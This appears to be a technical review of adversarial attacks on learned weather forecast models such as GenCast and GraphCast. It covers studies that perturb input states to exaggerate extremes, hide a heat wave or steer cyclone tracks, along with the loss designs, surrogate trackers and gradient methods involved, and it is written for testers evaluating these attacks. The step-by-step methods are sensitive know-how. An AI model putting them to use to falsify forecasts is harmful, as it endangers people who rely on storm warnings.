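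Imgrund and colleagues describe such events as the top 1% of measurements at each location, but their calculation is much stricter because it uses the 99th percentile of yearly maxima, which departures at a typical location exceed in only about one year in a hundred. They then average over the globe, which removes local differences. A temperature departure that is exceptional in a continental interior would be far beyond any on record in many tropical cities, yet the same threshold applies to both.

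The attacks exceeded the thresholds on average for all three variables:

| Variable | Average rise at the 0.25% budget | Average budget needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed at ten metres | 30.7 m/s | about 0.08% |
| Temperature at two metres | 24.6 °C | about 0.08% |
| Rainfall over 12 hours | 221 mm | less than 0.05% |

Two earlier attacks on diffusion models, the class of networks that includes GenCast, did much worse under the same conditions. AdvDM, designed for image generators, reached none of the thresholds within the largest budget. DP-Attacker, designed for models that control robots, reached only the temperature threshold.

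Sites further from the equator tended to need larger perturbations. The trend was statistically significant but modest, and even the hardest sites needed less than the largest budget on average across the three variables. Imgrund and colleagues suspect the grid causes this trend, because its points are further apart near the equator.

This is much stronger evidence than the WAAPO maps, because Imgrund and colleagues tested many places and dates, measured the change and compared it with other methods. But they report averages, not the share of attacks that reached a threshold, so their results don't show how often the attack worked. Some individual attacks probably fell short, because in a later test on the same targets they extrapolate beyond the largest budget for attacks that hadn't reached a threshold.

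The loss covered one grid point, so the averages also don't show what happened in the surrounding area. A rise of 30.7 m/s could be part of a broad storm or of something like the second row of the invented table. A tester who repeats the experiment can find out which by also recording the change at neighbouring points.

The largest rises are well beyond what an attacker would need. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* reports a rainfall threshold, calculated in the same way, of 0.06668, presumably in metres, or about 67 mm in 12 hours. The average rise of 221 mm is more than three times that. A forecast 24.6 °C too warm would make many forecasters suspect an error. The loss had no stopping point, so the optimiser kept raising the value as long as the budget and the number of steps allowed.

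### The heat wave that disappeared

The same problem occurred when Imgrund and colleagues tried to hide a real event, the European heat wave of 2006. They perturbed the input two and a half days before the peak, early enough for a realistic attack but late enough for GenCast to predict the heat correctly without the attack. This time the loss covered a box around the eastern part of the heat wave, and the optimiser minimised the temperature inside it.

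The attack removed the heat from the box but overshot. Around the North Sea, GenCast now predicted 5 to 10 °C, which Imgrund and colleagues call unnaturally mild. Ordinary summer temperatures would have been enough to hide a heat wave, but the loss fell by the same amount for each degree of cooling, whether from 35 to 34 °C or from 11 to 10 °C.

The cooling also spread beyond the box and removed the extreme heat from neighbouring areas. Imgrund and colleagues regard this as a sign of plausibility, since the whole event vanished instead of leaving a hole in the middle. The map may look plausible for that reason, because real heat waves cover large areas and a sharp edge would look odd. But this is a single case, and the loss contained no term for the weather outside the box, so it doesn't show that an attacker could control the spread.

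*Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* reports a larger test, on 219 extreme-rain events from 2022. It compares the attack of Imgrund and colleagues with a search that has the same goal but steers the steps by which GenCast turns noise into a forecast.

The paper measures side effects with the Fractions Skill Score, which compares the share of extreme-rain points in small neighbourhoods of two forecasts, so it tolerates slight shifts in position. A score of 1 is a perfect match. Outside the target area, forecasts under the adversarial attack scored 0.47 to 0.58 against the ordinary forecast. The steered forecasts scored about 0.96 at a setting that cut the target rainfall by 80%, while the attack cut it by 95%.

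The adversarial attack removed somewhat more rain but disturbed extreme rainfall in the rest of the world far more. Both searches had the same goal, so the lack of a loss term for the surroundings can't be the only cause of the disturbance. The freedom to change each input value separately probably also contributed.

### Stating a value and protecting the surroundings

Imgrund and colleagues suggest preventing the overshoot by specifying a target temperature, although they don't rerun the heat-wave case with one. If m is the mean temperature in the box and c is the temperature the attacker wants, the loss becomes:

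A = (m − c)²

The gradient shrinks as m approaches c and changes sign once m passes c, so the optimiser corrects an overshoot instead of extending it.

If any value in a range would do, the tester can use a hinge, a function that is zero on one side of a limit and rises on the other. With max(0, m − b), the loss falls to zero as the box cools to b and stays there with further cooling. The gradient below b is therefore zero, so the loss doesn't drive further cooling, but it doesn't correct an overshoot either.

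A hinge on each side closes that gap. Heinrich and colleagues use a penalty of this form to keep wind-power forecasts within bounds. It squares each predicted value's distance outside the bounds, which is zero for values inside them, then averages the squares over all predicted values and takes the square root.

None of these changes protects the weather outside the box. For that, the tester can add a penalty on departures from the ordinary forecast:

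A = (m − c)² + ρ · D²

D is the area-weighted root mean square difference between the perturbed and unperturbed forecasts outside the target region. The constant ρ sets how much a change outside the region counts relative to a miss inside it.

The invented example below has a target of 24 °C, an acceptable range of 22 to 26 °C and ρ = 1. The last four columns give the value of each loss.

| Forecast | m (°C) | D (°C) | Minimise m | Two-sided hinge | (m − c)² | (m − c)² + D² |
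|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34 | 0 | 34 | 8 | 100 | 100 |
| Overshoot | 12 | 8 | 12 | 10 | 144 | 208 |
| On target, but widespread change | 24 | 5 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Near target, with little change elsewhere | 25 | 1 | 25 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Open-ended minimisation ranks the forecast that overshoots first. A loss with a stated target ranks that forecast below no attack and puts the one that hits 24 °C exactly first, despite its changes elsewhere. Only the loss with the extra penalty ranks the last forecast first.

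If ρ is too large, the best option is to leave the forecast alone, because almost any perturbation changes something outside the box. The tester should therefore try several values of ρ and report both m and D for each. Deng and colleagues similarly report separate errors inside and outside the target.

Leaving a band around the box where changes carry no penalty also helps. Without it, the loss favours a sudden temperature jump at the edge, which would be physically odd and perhaps hard for the model to produce. The band is even more important for rainfall. When the steered search in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* reduced rain in the target area, some of it fell in neighbouring areas instead, which the paper considers physically reasonable. A penalty that began at the edge of the box would penalise that shift.

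With GenCast, the tester must also start the perturbed and unperturbed forecasts from the same random noise when calculating D. Otherwise the penalty would include differences that the perturbation didn't cause.

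## Creating, removing and moving a cyclone in the forecast

A weather model outputs temperature directly, so a tester can put it straight into the attack loss. It doesn't output cyclones, so a separate program, the tracker, has to search the forecast fields for them. Lam and colleagues had to write a tracker based on ECMWF's published rules to compare GraphCast's cyclone tracks with those of ECMWF's conventional forecast. To move a hurricane, an attacker has to change the fields so that the tracker finds the storm somewhere else.

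### The tracker's rules

Deng and colleagues use TempestExtremes, which picks out candidate points at each time step and then joins candidates from successive steps into tracks.

| Property | Rule |
|---|---|
| Low pressure | A local minimum of sea-level pressure, with no deeper one within 6° and a closed contour around it within 5.5° |
| Warm core | A maximum, within 1° of the candidate, in the thickness of the layer between 500 and 300 hPa, with a closed contour around it within 6.5° |
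| Movement | At most 8° from one position to the next, with no gap longer than 24 hours |
| Lifetime | At least 54 hours |
| Strength and place | At least ten time steps with wind of 10 m/s or more, over terrain no higher than 150 m, between 50° S and 50° N |

Warm air takes up more room than cold air, so the layer between two pressure levels is thicker where the air is warm. This difference in thickness distinguishes warm-centred tropical cyclones from the cold-centred storms of middle latitudes. The paper's supplement gives the pressure contour as 200 hPa, presumably a mistake for 200 Pa (2 hPa), because the pressure in even the strongest cyclones is only about 100 hPa lower than in their surroundings.

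The tracker has no usable gradient because its rules are all-or-nothing. For example, raising the wind speed at one position from 9.7 to 9.8 m/s doesn't change the tracker's output, so the gradient is zero. Raising it from 9.9 to 10 m/s may complete a track and add a cyclone, and the gradient doesn't exist at that jump.

The rules also make a cyclone easier to remove than to create. A false cyclone must satisfy every rule for at least 54 hours, but an attack can remove a real one by breaking a single rule at enough time steps. A 72-hour GraphCast forecast has 12 steps and a track needs ten qualifying steps, so an attack that makes three steps fail removes the whole track.

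### Proxy losses

One way round the missing gradient is a proxy, a differentiable quantity that usually changes when the cyclone does. Imgrund and colleagues used wind speed for Hurricane Katrina, which made its main landfall near New Orleans in August 2005. They perturbed GenCast's input two and a half days before the storm's peak, with the aim of lowering the wind at the original landfall point and raising it at another. In its simplest form, such a loss is:

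A = (wind speed at the original point) − (wind speed at the new point)

The forecast storm then headed for the new point instead of New Orleans. Imgrund and colleagues traced its path from the position of the lowest sea-level pressure at each step. The low pressure moved with the wind even though pressure wasn't part of the loss, which suggests that the model had moved a storm and not just a patch of strong wind. But this method produces a path however weak the storm becomes, because every map has a lowest pressure somewhere. A tracker would also check the storm's warm core and lifetime. Imgrund and colleagues don't report how far apart the two points were, and Katrina is their only example of a moved storm.

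For Cyclone Amphan, which brought heavy rain and flooding to India, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka in May 2020, the attack used rainfall as the proxy and minimised it in a box over the threatened region. Without the attack, GenCast correctly predicted that the storm would intensify before landfall. The perturbed forecast had no rain in the box. In the preceding steps, the storm dropped its rain over the sea and weakened before it reached land, which Imgrund and colleagues consider plausible. They didn't run a tracker on this forecast either, so it may still have contained a weaker, drier cyclone.

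Earlier work with conventional models shows how a storm can survive such an attack. *Potential of 4d-VAR for exigent forecasting of severe weather* (2011) describes a search for small changes to the starting state of a simulated Hurricane Andrew that would weaken the wind over built-up areas at landfall. The changes weakened the wind at the targeted place and time, but the hurricane persisted and the wind there soon recovered.

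Pressure is a more direct proxy than wind or rain. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, used it to look for plausible disasters, not to attack a forecast. Hurricane Fiona moved north to Canada in September 2022, and they asked what starting weather would have sent it west into the United States coast, as happened with Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The main term of their loss was:

(h − g)²

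Here h is the forecast height of the 1000 hPa level at the grid point nearest Sandy's landfall, and g is the target height, −1,000 m. Under a deep low, the calculated height of this level is below sea level, and −1,000 m corresponds to a sea-level pressure of roughly 890 hPa. Two other terms penalised large changes to the starting state and abrupt adjustments in the first hour of the forecast.

Hakim and Agrawal ran the search for 1,000 iterations on a 48-hour forecast, using a version of NeuralGCM with 2.8° grid spacing. Within the first 200 iterations, the forecast storm moved from near Nova Scotia to the target. The remaining iterations deepened it to 919 hPa, compared with 976 hPa in the ordinary forecast and 940 hPa for the real Sandy. With the same settings, the search moved four other Atlantic hurricanes to the same stretch of coast. They also made 1,000 forecasts of Fiona from random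 temperature perturbations of similar size, and none came close to the target. The model's grid is too coarse to represent a hurricane's core, so these results concern the position of a large low-pressure system more than the hurricane itself.

When Hakim and Agrawal shortened the forecast to 12 hours, there was too little time to divert Fiona. The optimiser instead left Fiona close to its ordinary track and created a second storm at the target. The loss depended only on the pressure at a single point, so any deep low there would reduce it. To move a storm, a tester therefore also needs a loss term for the place it should leave, like the first term in the Katrina loss.

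Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, also use a proxy for the track because they can't differentiate the track directly. They draw a 10° by 10° box around the cyclone's expected position on day five and maximise the change in FuXi's forecast inside it, measured as an energy that combines differences in wind, temperature and surface pressure. For Typhoon Chanthu, the perturbation moved the five-day position by more than 1,400 km. It had a similar effect in WRF, a conventional physics model, so the sensitivity wasn't specific to the neural network. But any difference inside the box raises the energy, so a tester who uses this loss can't control where the typhoon goes.

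### A differentiable copy of the tracker

Deng and colleagues wanted to specify the track itself. During the optimisation, their method, Cyc-Attack, replaces TempestExtremes with a surrogate, a neural network trained to imitate it. The surrogate, DeepLabV3+, was designed to outline objects in photographs. It takes the same four fields as the tracker (sea-level pressure, layer thickness, wind speed at ten metres and terrain height) and estimates the probability that TempestExtremes would place a cyclone at each grid point. These probabilities have a gradient because they change smoothly with these fields.

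The surrogate handles one time step at a time, so the same network works for a three-day or a nine-day forecast. But it can't apply the rules on movement and lifetime, which depend on several steps. Deng and colleagues therefore use the surrogate only to find the perturbation, and run TempestExtremes itself to score the result.

Training the surrogate is difficult because fewer than 0.01% of grid points hold a cyclone at any one time. A network that always answered "no cyclone" would be right at more than 99.99% of points and would be useless. Deng and colleagues make two changes to deal with this imbalance. They first widen each label, so that a cyclone covers a small disc instead of one point:

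z = exp(−d² / 2σ²) for d ≤ R, and z = 0 further out

Here d is the distance from the cyclone's centre in grid points, R is the radius of the disc, and σ controls how quickly the label fades. With σ = 1, for example, z is 1 at the centre, 0.61 one point away and 0.14 two points away. With R = 2, the disc contains 13 points. Where two discs overlap, each point takes the larger value.

They also change the loss used for training. If p is the surrogate's probability at a grid point, the training loss is the sum over all points of:

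−[(1 − p)² z log p + p² (1 − z) log(1 − p)]

Without the two squared factors, this would be cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The factors come from focal loss, which was developed for detecting objects in images, and they reduce the influence of points that the network already gets right. At an empty point with p = 0.01, the factor p² is 0.0001, so tens of thousands of such points no longer outweigh the few that matter. Standard focal loss uses labels of zero or one, which Deng and colleagues replace with the widened labels.

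The radius affects how many real cyclone points the surrogate finds and how many false ones it marks. Without widening, the surrogate found 99% of the cyclone points on test maps, but it also marked 0.67% of the empty ones, which is more than 400 false points on a 1° map of the world. At a radius of 1, it found 59% of the cyclone points and marked about six false ones per map. Deng and colleagues chose a radius of 2, at which it found 81% and marked about 13 false points. At a radius of 3, it found 93% and marked about 45 false points.

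Two details of the training data are unclear. The main text describes the training fields as GraphCast forecasts, but the supplement describes them as ERA5 data. Deng and colleagues say they left out maps without a cyclone, yet their training, validation and test sets add up to 3,420 maps, which is exactly 12 for each of the 285 storms they started with. Both points are worth checking in the published code before trying to reproduce the surrogate.

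Other researchers have built differentiable cyclone detectors for other purposes. cBottle, the model introduced in *Climate in a Bottle* (2025), generates plausible global weather for a given date and sea-surface temperature. According to *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators* (2026), a separate network maps the probability of a tropical cyclone and steers the generator toward states that contain one. The map has only 768 cells for the whole globe, so a single cyclone fills a much larger share of it than one point does on a 1° grid. But cBottle's generator doesn't start from an analysis, so steering it isn't an attack on a forecast.

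### Editing the forecast

Once the surrogate is trained, Cyc-Attack first alters GraphCast's finished forecast rather than its input. The target is a false track that starts at the same point as the original track and covers the same distance in each step, but gradually turns away from it. The tracks of any other cyclones in the forecast stay unchanged in the target.

PGD then adjusts the forecast fields until the surrogate's output matches the target. Deng and colleagues found that standard PGD scattered false cyclones across the map when the target at each step was a single point, so they also widen the target, usually by one grid point.

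The surrogate's mistakes cause another problem. Suppose the false track passes through a point where TempestExtremes finds no cyclone, but the surrogate wrongly gives a probability of 0.9. The focal factor there is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, so the point has almost no influence on the gradient and the optimiser does little to create a cyclone there. To prevent this, Deng and colleagues add a calibration mask that marks the points where the target differs from the tracker's original output but the surrogate already agrees with the target. At these points they change the exponent in the focal factor from 2 to 0, so the factor becomes 1 and each point keeps its full weight.

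Widening the target has a side effect, because it gives TempestExtremes several candidate points to choose from at each step. The resulting track can zigzag between them, which a forecaster would notice. On Hurricane Zeta, larger radii tended to produce more zigzags. Cyc-Attack limits this by multiplying each PGD step by a weight:

w = exp(−D² / 2s²)

D is the distance to the nearest point of the ordinary or false track at that time, and s sets how quickly the weight falls. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so without the weight, a grid point on the other side of the world would change by as much per step as one in the storm's path. The attack loss also penalizes changes to the forecast. This penalty is zero on the two tracks and grows with distance from them.

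### Carrying the change back to the input

GraphCast may not be able to produce an edited forecast from any input. To attack the model itself, Deng and colleagues have to find a change to its two input states that leads to the false track. They do this in three stages.

1. Cyc-Attack edits the forecast as described above.
2. The optimiser looks for an input perturbation that makes GraphCast's own forecast resemble the edited one. The loss is the squared difference between the two forecasts near the ordinary and false tracks, with penalties for changing the forecast elsewhere and for the size of the perturbation.
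3. Starting from that perturbation, the optimiser drops the edited forecast and minimises the surrogate's loss on GraphCast's forecast directly. The gradient now runs from the surrogate back through every forecast step to the input.

The edited forecast gives the search a pressure, a wind and a layer thickness to aim for at every step. This helps the search get started when the ordinary forecast has calm weather where the false track should go, because the surrogate's probability there is close to zero and its gradient may offer little guidance. No input value may change by more than three standard deviations, a generous limit.

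### How often the track moved

Deng and colleagues began with 285 tropical cyclones from 2019 to 2024 and made a 72-hour forecast for each, starting when the storm formed. For the attacks, they kept only the 149 forecasts in which TempestExtremes found a track. A second set has ten major storms, each with a 228-hour forecast (38 steps).

An attack counts as a hit if at least half of the positions on a target track lie within 1° of the track that TempestExtremes finds after the attack, or within 2° for the longer forecasts. A false alarm is a track that matches no target, or matches one only at the start and then diverges.

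For comparison, they ran three other gradient attacks with the same surrogate. ALA was designed for renewable-energy forecasts and uses the Adam optimiser. The other two are the wind-power attack of Heinrich and colleagues and the GenCast attack of Imgrund and colleagues. Each cell below gives the track detection rate, then the false alarm rate.

| Method | Forecast edited, 72 hours | Forecast edited, 228 hours | Input changed, 228 hours |
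|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc-Attack | 0.557 / 0.054 | 0.750 / 0.083 | 0.647 / 0.235 |
| ALA | 0.320 / 0.139 | 0.222 / 0.593 | 0.040 / 0.640 |
| Method of Imgrund and colleagues | 0.298 / 0.153 | 0.100 / 0.700 | not tested |
| Method of Heinrich and colleagues | 0.104 / 0.599 | 0.021 / 0.880 | not tested |
| Cyc-Attack without widened targets | 0.280 / 0.094 | 0.500 / 0.208 | not tested |
| Cyc-Attack without distance weights | 0.066 / 0.528 | 0.028 / 0.890 | not tested |

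Cyc-Attack has the highest detection rate in every column. Its advantage in editing forecasts depends heavily on the distance weights, and widening the targets also helps (last two rows). There is no such breakdown for the attack on the input, so the contribution of the second stage is unknown. Deng and colleagues also tried a method that estimates gradients from repeated runs of the tracker. It matched none of the targets for the ten major storms and hadn't converged after about an hour and a half of computing.

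Only the last column is evidence about GraphCast, and it covers just ten storms. Cyc-Attack's rates of 0.647 and 0.235 correspond to 11 and 4 out of 17, while ALA's 0.040 and 0.640 correspond to 1 and 16 out of 25. Because the denominators differ, the rates appear to be shares of the tracks that TempestExtremes found after each attack, rather than shares of the target tracks, which would be the same for both methods. If so, an attack that erased the storm and put nothing in its place wouldn't lower the detection rate. Some of the hits may also be other cyclones in the forecast, which the attack only had to leave unchanged.

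Cyc-Attack still produced 11 matching tracks to ALA's one. But 0.647 isn't the probability that an attacker can send a given cyclone along a chosen path. Estimating that would require counting every attempt, including those that left no track, and scoring only the cyclone the attack was meant to move.

### How far a storm can be moved

The target's distance from the ordinary track also affects success. Deng and colleagues map their results for two sets of targets, on average about 1,150 km and 440 km away, but they don't say which set the rates above describe. They examine distance more closely in a series of attacks on the input for Hurricane Zeta of 2020.

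| Target | Average distance from the ordinary track | Share of target points matched | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cyclone | – | – | Ordinary track removed |
| Farthest track | 755 km | 0% | Ordinary track removed, but no new track |
| Second farthest | 480 km | 40% | Miss |
| Second nearest | 240 km | 40% | Hit |
| Nearest | 180 km | 50% | Hit |

Removal worked, as the tracker's rules would suggest, in that TempestExtremes no longer found a track. But this would also happen if the storm had fallen just short of one threshold. A forecaster might still see a low with strong wind and heavy rain on the map, so a tester should check the pressure, wind and rain fields before calling the storm hidden.

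With the target 480 km away, TempestExtremes found a few cyclone points along the first part of the false track, but the storm then left that track. To explain why distant targets fail, Deng and colleagues suggest that the necessary perturbation may exceed the budget, or that GraphCast may be unable to produce the edited forecast from any allowed change to its two input states.

The two hits are weaker evidence than they look, because the longer forecasts allow an error of 2°, or about 220 km, and the nearest target was on average only 180 km from the ordinary track. A storm that stayed on its ordinary track would probably have counted as a hit. The same may be true at 240 km, because each false track starts at the ordinary one and drifts away, so its early positions are closer than the average. A tester can check this by scoring the unperturbed forecast against the same target. If that also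 counts as a hit, the target is too close for the chosen tolerance.

In the Zeta series, the attack removed the storm but failed to put it on a distant track, and the series doesn't show how far the attack can steer it. Hakim and Agrawal moved Fiona much further, from near Nova Scotia to the mid-Atlantic coast of the United States, within 48 hours. They used a different model and penalised the size of the perturbation instead of capping it, so the distances aren't directly comparable. They also specified only where the storm should end up, which is easier than fixing its position at 38 successive steps.

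### Moved storms that lose their sharpness

Froelich and Engelke (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, attacked cyclone forecasts from Operational GraphCast, a version of GraphCast with 0.25° grid spacing. Standard attacks controlled the cyclones' tracks effectively, but the perturbed storms lacked the steep changes in temperature, wind and geopotential that a real cyclone has over short distances.

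Learned weather models tend to blur such features even without an attack. Most are trained to minimise squared error, and a sharp storm in slightly the wrong place counts as two errors, one where the storm should be and one where the model puts it, so a smoother storm scores better. *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (2026) reports that GraphCast systematically under-forecasts rapid intensification. Froelich and Engelke found that attacks made the blurring worse, even in a version of the model fine-tuned to keep more small-scale detail.

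Their work is a conference abstract and gives no figures for the number of storms, the distance moved or the amount of blurring, but it does point to a gap in the tests on coarser grids. At 1°, neighbouring points are up to 111 km apart, and a hurricane's most violent winds often lie within 50 km of its centre, so the fields that Cyc-Attack altered couldn't show a realistic core with or without an attack. A tester working at 0.25° can compare the perturbed storm with the one in the ordinary forecast, for example by its lowest pressure, its strongest wind and how steeply the pressure changes around the centre. Comparing it with the real storm would also count the blurring that the model produces without an attack.

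### A cyclone where there was none

None of these studies has made a tracker detect a tropical cyclone in a forecast that previously contained none. Arif and colleagues list creating a false hurricane among an attacker's possible goals, along with moving, delaying or hiding a real one, but all their experiments concern temperature.

The false winds that Imgrund and colleagues produced at 100 populated places come closest to a cyclone in strength. At the largest budget, the average rise in wind speed was close to 33 m/s, the threshold for a hurricane. But strong wind at one grid point isn't a cyclone, and they ran no tracker. TempestExtremes, with the settings described above, couldn't have found a track anyway, because the forecasts lasted 48 hours and a track needs 54. One of the sites they name, Leipzig, is also north of the tracker's limit of 50° N.

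Cyc-Attack starts every false track at the first position of an existing one, so it always has a storm to move. When its target for Zeta was 755 km away, the attack had to create a cyclone far from the original, and no track appeared. Hakim and Agrawal's 12-hour experiment did produce a new second storm, but it was an extratropical cyclone, which draws its energy from temperature contrasts in middle latitudes. A tracker that requires a warm core might have ignored it.

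A learned model can turn a weak disturbance into a hurricane. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, added a small area of low pressure to the average July-to-September atmosphere over the tropical Atlantic and ran Pangu-Weather from that state. If the initial low was more than about 5 hPa deep, it developed into a hurricane and followed a realistic path to the northwest. Weaker lows didn't intensify, and a strong low quickly decayed when the researchers removed all water vapour from the starting state. They built these disturbances by hand and didn't try to conceal them, and a new 5 hPa low in the open tropical Atlantic would be easy to see on a weather map.

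No one has yet tested whether an optimiser could achieve the same on a particular day with a less conspicuous change. The 136 storms that Deng and colleagues set aside are a convenient starting point, because TempestExtremes found no track for any of them in GraphCast's ordinary forecast. But these are real cyclones at the time they formed, so the starting state already contains a disturbance that could develop. A stricter test would use dates with no such disturbance near the target, require a track of at least 54 hours over warm water, and run the tracker on the forecast with and without the perturbation.

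## Computing gradients through a multi-step forecast

The optimiser needs the gradient of the attack loss with respect to the starting state. Backpropagation computes this gradient with one forecast and one pass backwards through it. The tester could instead change one input value at a time, rerun the forecast and measure how much the loss changes. However, GraphCast at 1° has about 10.8 million values in its two input states, so a single gradient would take about 10.8 million forecasts.

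### The chain rule, applied backwards

Take a model with one input state, such as FourCastNet, so that xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ). A small change in xₖ causes a change in xₖ₊₁ that is close to linear:

change in xₖ₊₁ ≈ Jₖ · (change in xₖ)

Jₖ is the Jacobian of the step, a matrix with one row for each output value and one column for each input value. Each entry gives the change in one output per unit of change in one input. Over n steps, a perturbation δ passes through the Jacobians one after another:

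change in xₙ ≈ Jₙ₋₁ ⋯ J₁J₀ · δ

If the attack loss A depends only on the last state, its gradient with respect to the starting state is:

g₀ = J₀ᵀJ₁ᵀ ⋯ Jₙ₋₁ᵀ gₙ

Here gₙ is the gradient of A with respect to the last forecast state, and ᵀ marks the transpose, which swaps a matrix's rows and columns.

The order of multiplication decides whether the calculation is feasible. The Jacobian for a state of 5.4 million values has about 29 trillion entries, which would fill more than 100 terabytes. But gₙ is only an array of the same shape as a weather state, and multiplying it by a transposed Jacobian gives another array of that shape. The program therefore starts at the end of the forecast and repeats one operation:

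gₖ = Jₖᵀ gₖ₊₁

This operation is a vector-Jacobian product. PyTorch and JAX compute it by going backwards through the layers of the network, without building the Jacobian. After n such products, the result is g₀.

Some losses depend on several forecast steps. Cyc-Attack's loss covers all 38 steps of the cyclone forecast, and Whittaker and Di Luca's heatwave loss covers the last five days of the run. For such losses, each gₖ gets an extra term, the direct gradient of A with respect to xₖ, and one backward pass is still enough.

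A tester can check the gradient g₀ without knowing the network's internals. The tester picks a random direction v and a small number h, runs the forecast from x + hv and from x − hv, and divides the difference between the two losses by 2h. The answer should be close to the dot product of g₀ and v. A mismatch at every small h usually means some part of the program, such as a regridding step, blocks the gradient. Repeating the check with h as large as the perturbation budget shows whether the linear approximation still holds at that size.

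### Two input states

GraphCast and GenCast compute xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, xₖ₋₁), so each state affects two later ones directly. It enters one step as the current state and the next step as the earlier one. Write Bₖ for the Jacobian of xₖ₊₁ with respect to the current state and Cₖ for the Jacobian with respect to the earlier one. The backward rule then has two terms:

gₖ = Bₖᵀ gₖ₊₁ + Cₖ₊₁ᵀ gₖ₊₂

The program sets gₙ₊₁ to zero and works back to the two inputs:

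g₀ = B₀ᵀ g₁ + C₁ᵀ g₂

g₋₁ = C₀ᵀ g₁

The gradient with respect to the earlier input, x₋₁, has a single term because the model uses that input only in the first step. Each of the two parts of the perturbation follows the gradient for its own input.

Having two inputs also lets the optimiser change the trend between them. A toy model that forecasts a single number by continuing a straight line, xₖ₊₁ = 2xₖ − xₖ₋₁, shows the effect. After four steps, x₄ = 5x₀ − 4x₋₁. Adding 0.1 to both inputs changes x₄ by only 0.1. Adding 0.1 to x₀ and subtracting 0.1 from x₋₁ changes it by 0.9, because the model now extends a steeper line.

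A weather model that takes two input states uses the difference between them, though it won't extend the trend mechanically. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, note that GraphCast's two inputs let the optimiser refine short-term tendencies. They give this as one reason their adjusted starting states helped Pangu-Weather much less, since that model takes only one state. A tester who perturbs only the later of two inputs still changes the trend, but can't set the state and the trend separately.

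### A model with two variables

A small example shows how a perturbation can grow even in a model where every disturbance eventually dies out. The model has two variables, p and q:

pₖ₊₁ = 0.9pₖ + 1.0qₖ

qₖ₊₁ = 0.8qₖ

Its Jacobian is the same at every step. Written row by row, it is J = [[0.9, 1.0], [0, 0.8]], and four steps multiply a perturbation by:

J⁴ = [[0.6561, 2.465], [0, 0.4096]]

A change of 0.1 in q therefore moves p by 0.2465 after four steps, while the change in q itself has shrunk to 0.041.

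The eigenvalues of J are 0.9 and 0.8. The model multiplies its two natural patterns by these factors at each step, and since both are below one, any disturbance eventually fades. But q adds to p at every step, and for a while it adds more than p loses.

Backpropagation finds this sensitivity without computing J⁴. Suppose the attacker wants to raise p after four steps. The gradient of p with respect to the last state is (1, 0), and each multiplication by Jᵀ goes back one step:

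(1, 0) → (0.9, 1.0) → (0.81, 1.7) → (0.729, 2.17) → (0.6561, 2.465)

The last pair is the top row of J⁴. It shows that an initial change in q is almost four times as effective as an equal change in p, although the attacker's goal involves only p. Similarly, the best place to perturb a weather model may be far from the target and in a different variable.

Longer forecasts show two other kinds of behaviour. The table gives the change in p caused by an initial change of 0.1 in q, first for the model above and then for the same model with 1.1 in place of 0.9.

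| Steps | Change in p, with 0.9 | Change in p, with 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 2.2 |
| 40 | 0.015 | 15 |

With a factor of 0.9, the effect peaks at six steps and then fades. At 40 steps the gradient has nearly vanished, so only a large perturbation would make a difference. With a factor of 1.1, the gradient explodes, so an attack update size that suits a four-step forecast would overshoot badly in a 40-step one.

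In a real weather model the Jacobian depends on the weather, so perturbations grow by different amounts from day to day. Meteorologists call the initial perturbations that grow most over a chosen period "singular vectors". According to Price and colleagues, ECMWF adds such perturbations to the initial states of its conventional ensemble forecast because the ensemble would otherwise spread too little.

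### Growth and rounding in long rollouts

Vonich and Hakim added random noise to the geopotential in GraphCast's starting state, with an amplitude of about a quarter of ECMWF's typical analysis error, and compared the forecasts with and without the noise. The difference shrank at first, then doubled about once a day from day three until it levelled off.

The loss has almost no gradient with respect to patterns that the model removes in the first step. In their later study on separating model error from errors in the starting state, Vonich and Hakim point out that such fine-grained changes have little effect on the loss. If these changes get into the perturbation, the optimisation therefore does little to remove them.

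Growing patterns have the opposite problem because the gradient becomes very large but is accurate over only a very small range. A difference that doubles every day grows about 130-fold in a week. The perturbed forecast can only move so far from the original, and a linear approximation doesn't include that limit.

Growth also amplifies rounding errors. Single precision, the usual 32-bit number format, keeps about seven significant digits. An error of one part in ten million that doubles daily reaches about 0.2% after 14 days and would be as large as the forecast values well before day 32. Double precision keeps about 16 digits, so the same growth over 32 days leaves the error below one part in a million. This rough calculation fits what Vonich and Hakim did. They stopped at 14 days in single precision, because longer forecasts needed ever finer adjustments to the starting state, and used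 double precision to reach 32 days.

Even with enough digits, the optimiser can get stuck if it has to fit a long forecast all at once. Vonich and Hakim therefore lengthened the forecast in stages:

1. They started from ERA5 and adjusted the two input states until a two-day forecast followed the real weather closely.
2. They extended the forecast by three days and continued from the adjusted states.
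3. They repeated this up to the maximum length, with 100 iterations per stage for forecasts under ten days, 50 for those between 10 and 20 days, and 25 for longer ones.

They also reduced the step size for forecasts longer than 14 days. The later study, which covers forecasts of up to ten days, sets the starting step size at each stage in inverse proportion to the forecast length. This keeps the loss from jumping as longer forecasts make it more sensitive to each update.

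The staged search cut the ten-day error by 77% to 91% for all 732 start times. The researchers extended the search to 32 days for 61 of the start times, and the adjusted forecasts of the 500 hPa level still showed statistically significant skill on day 33. Gradients through GraphCast therefore remain useful over far more steps than any of the attacks have needed.

That doesn't mean a month-long attack would work. Vonich and Hakim compared the forecast with the real weather at every step, so the early steps guided the search while the gradient was still well behaved. They also aimed for the real weather, which the ordinary forecast already follows closely at first. An attack that specifies only the last step has no early targets to guide it. If the false forecast covers the whole period, as a false cyclone track does, a tester could use their method and match the first two days of the track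 before adding later days.

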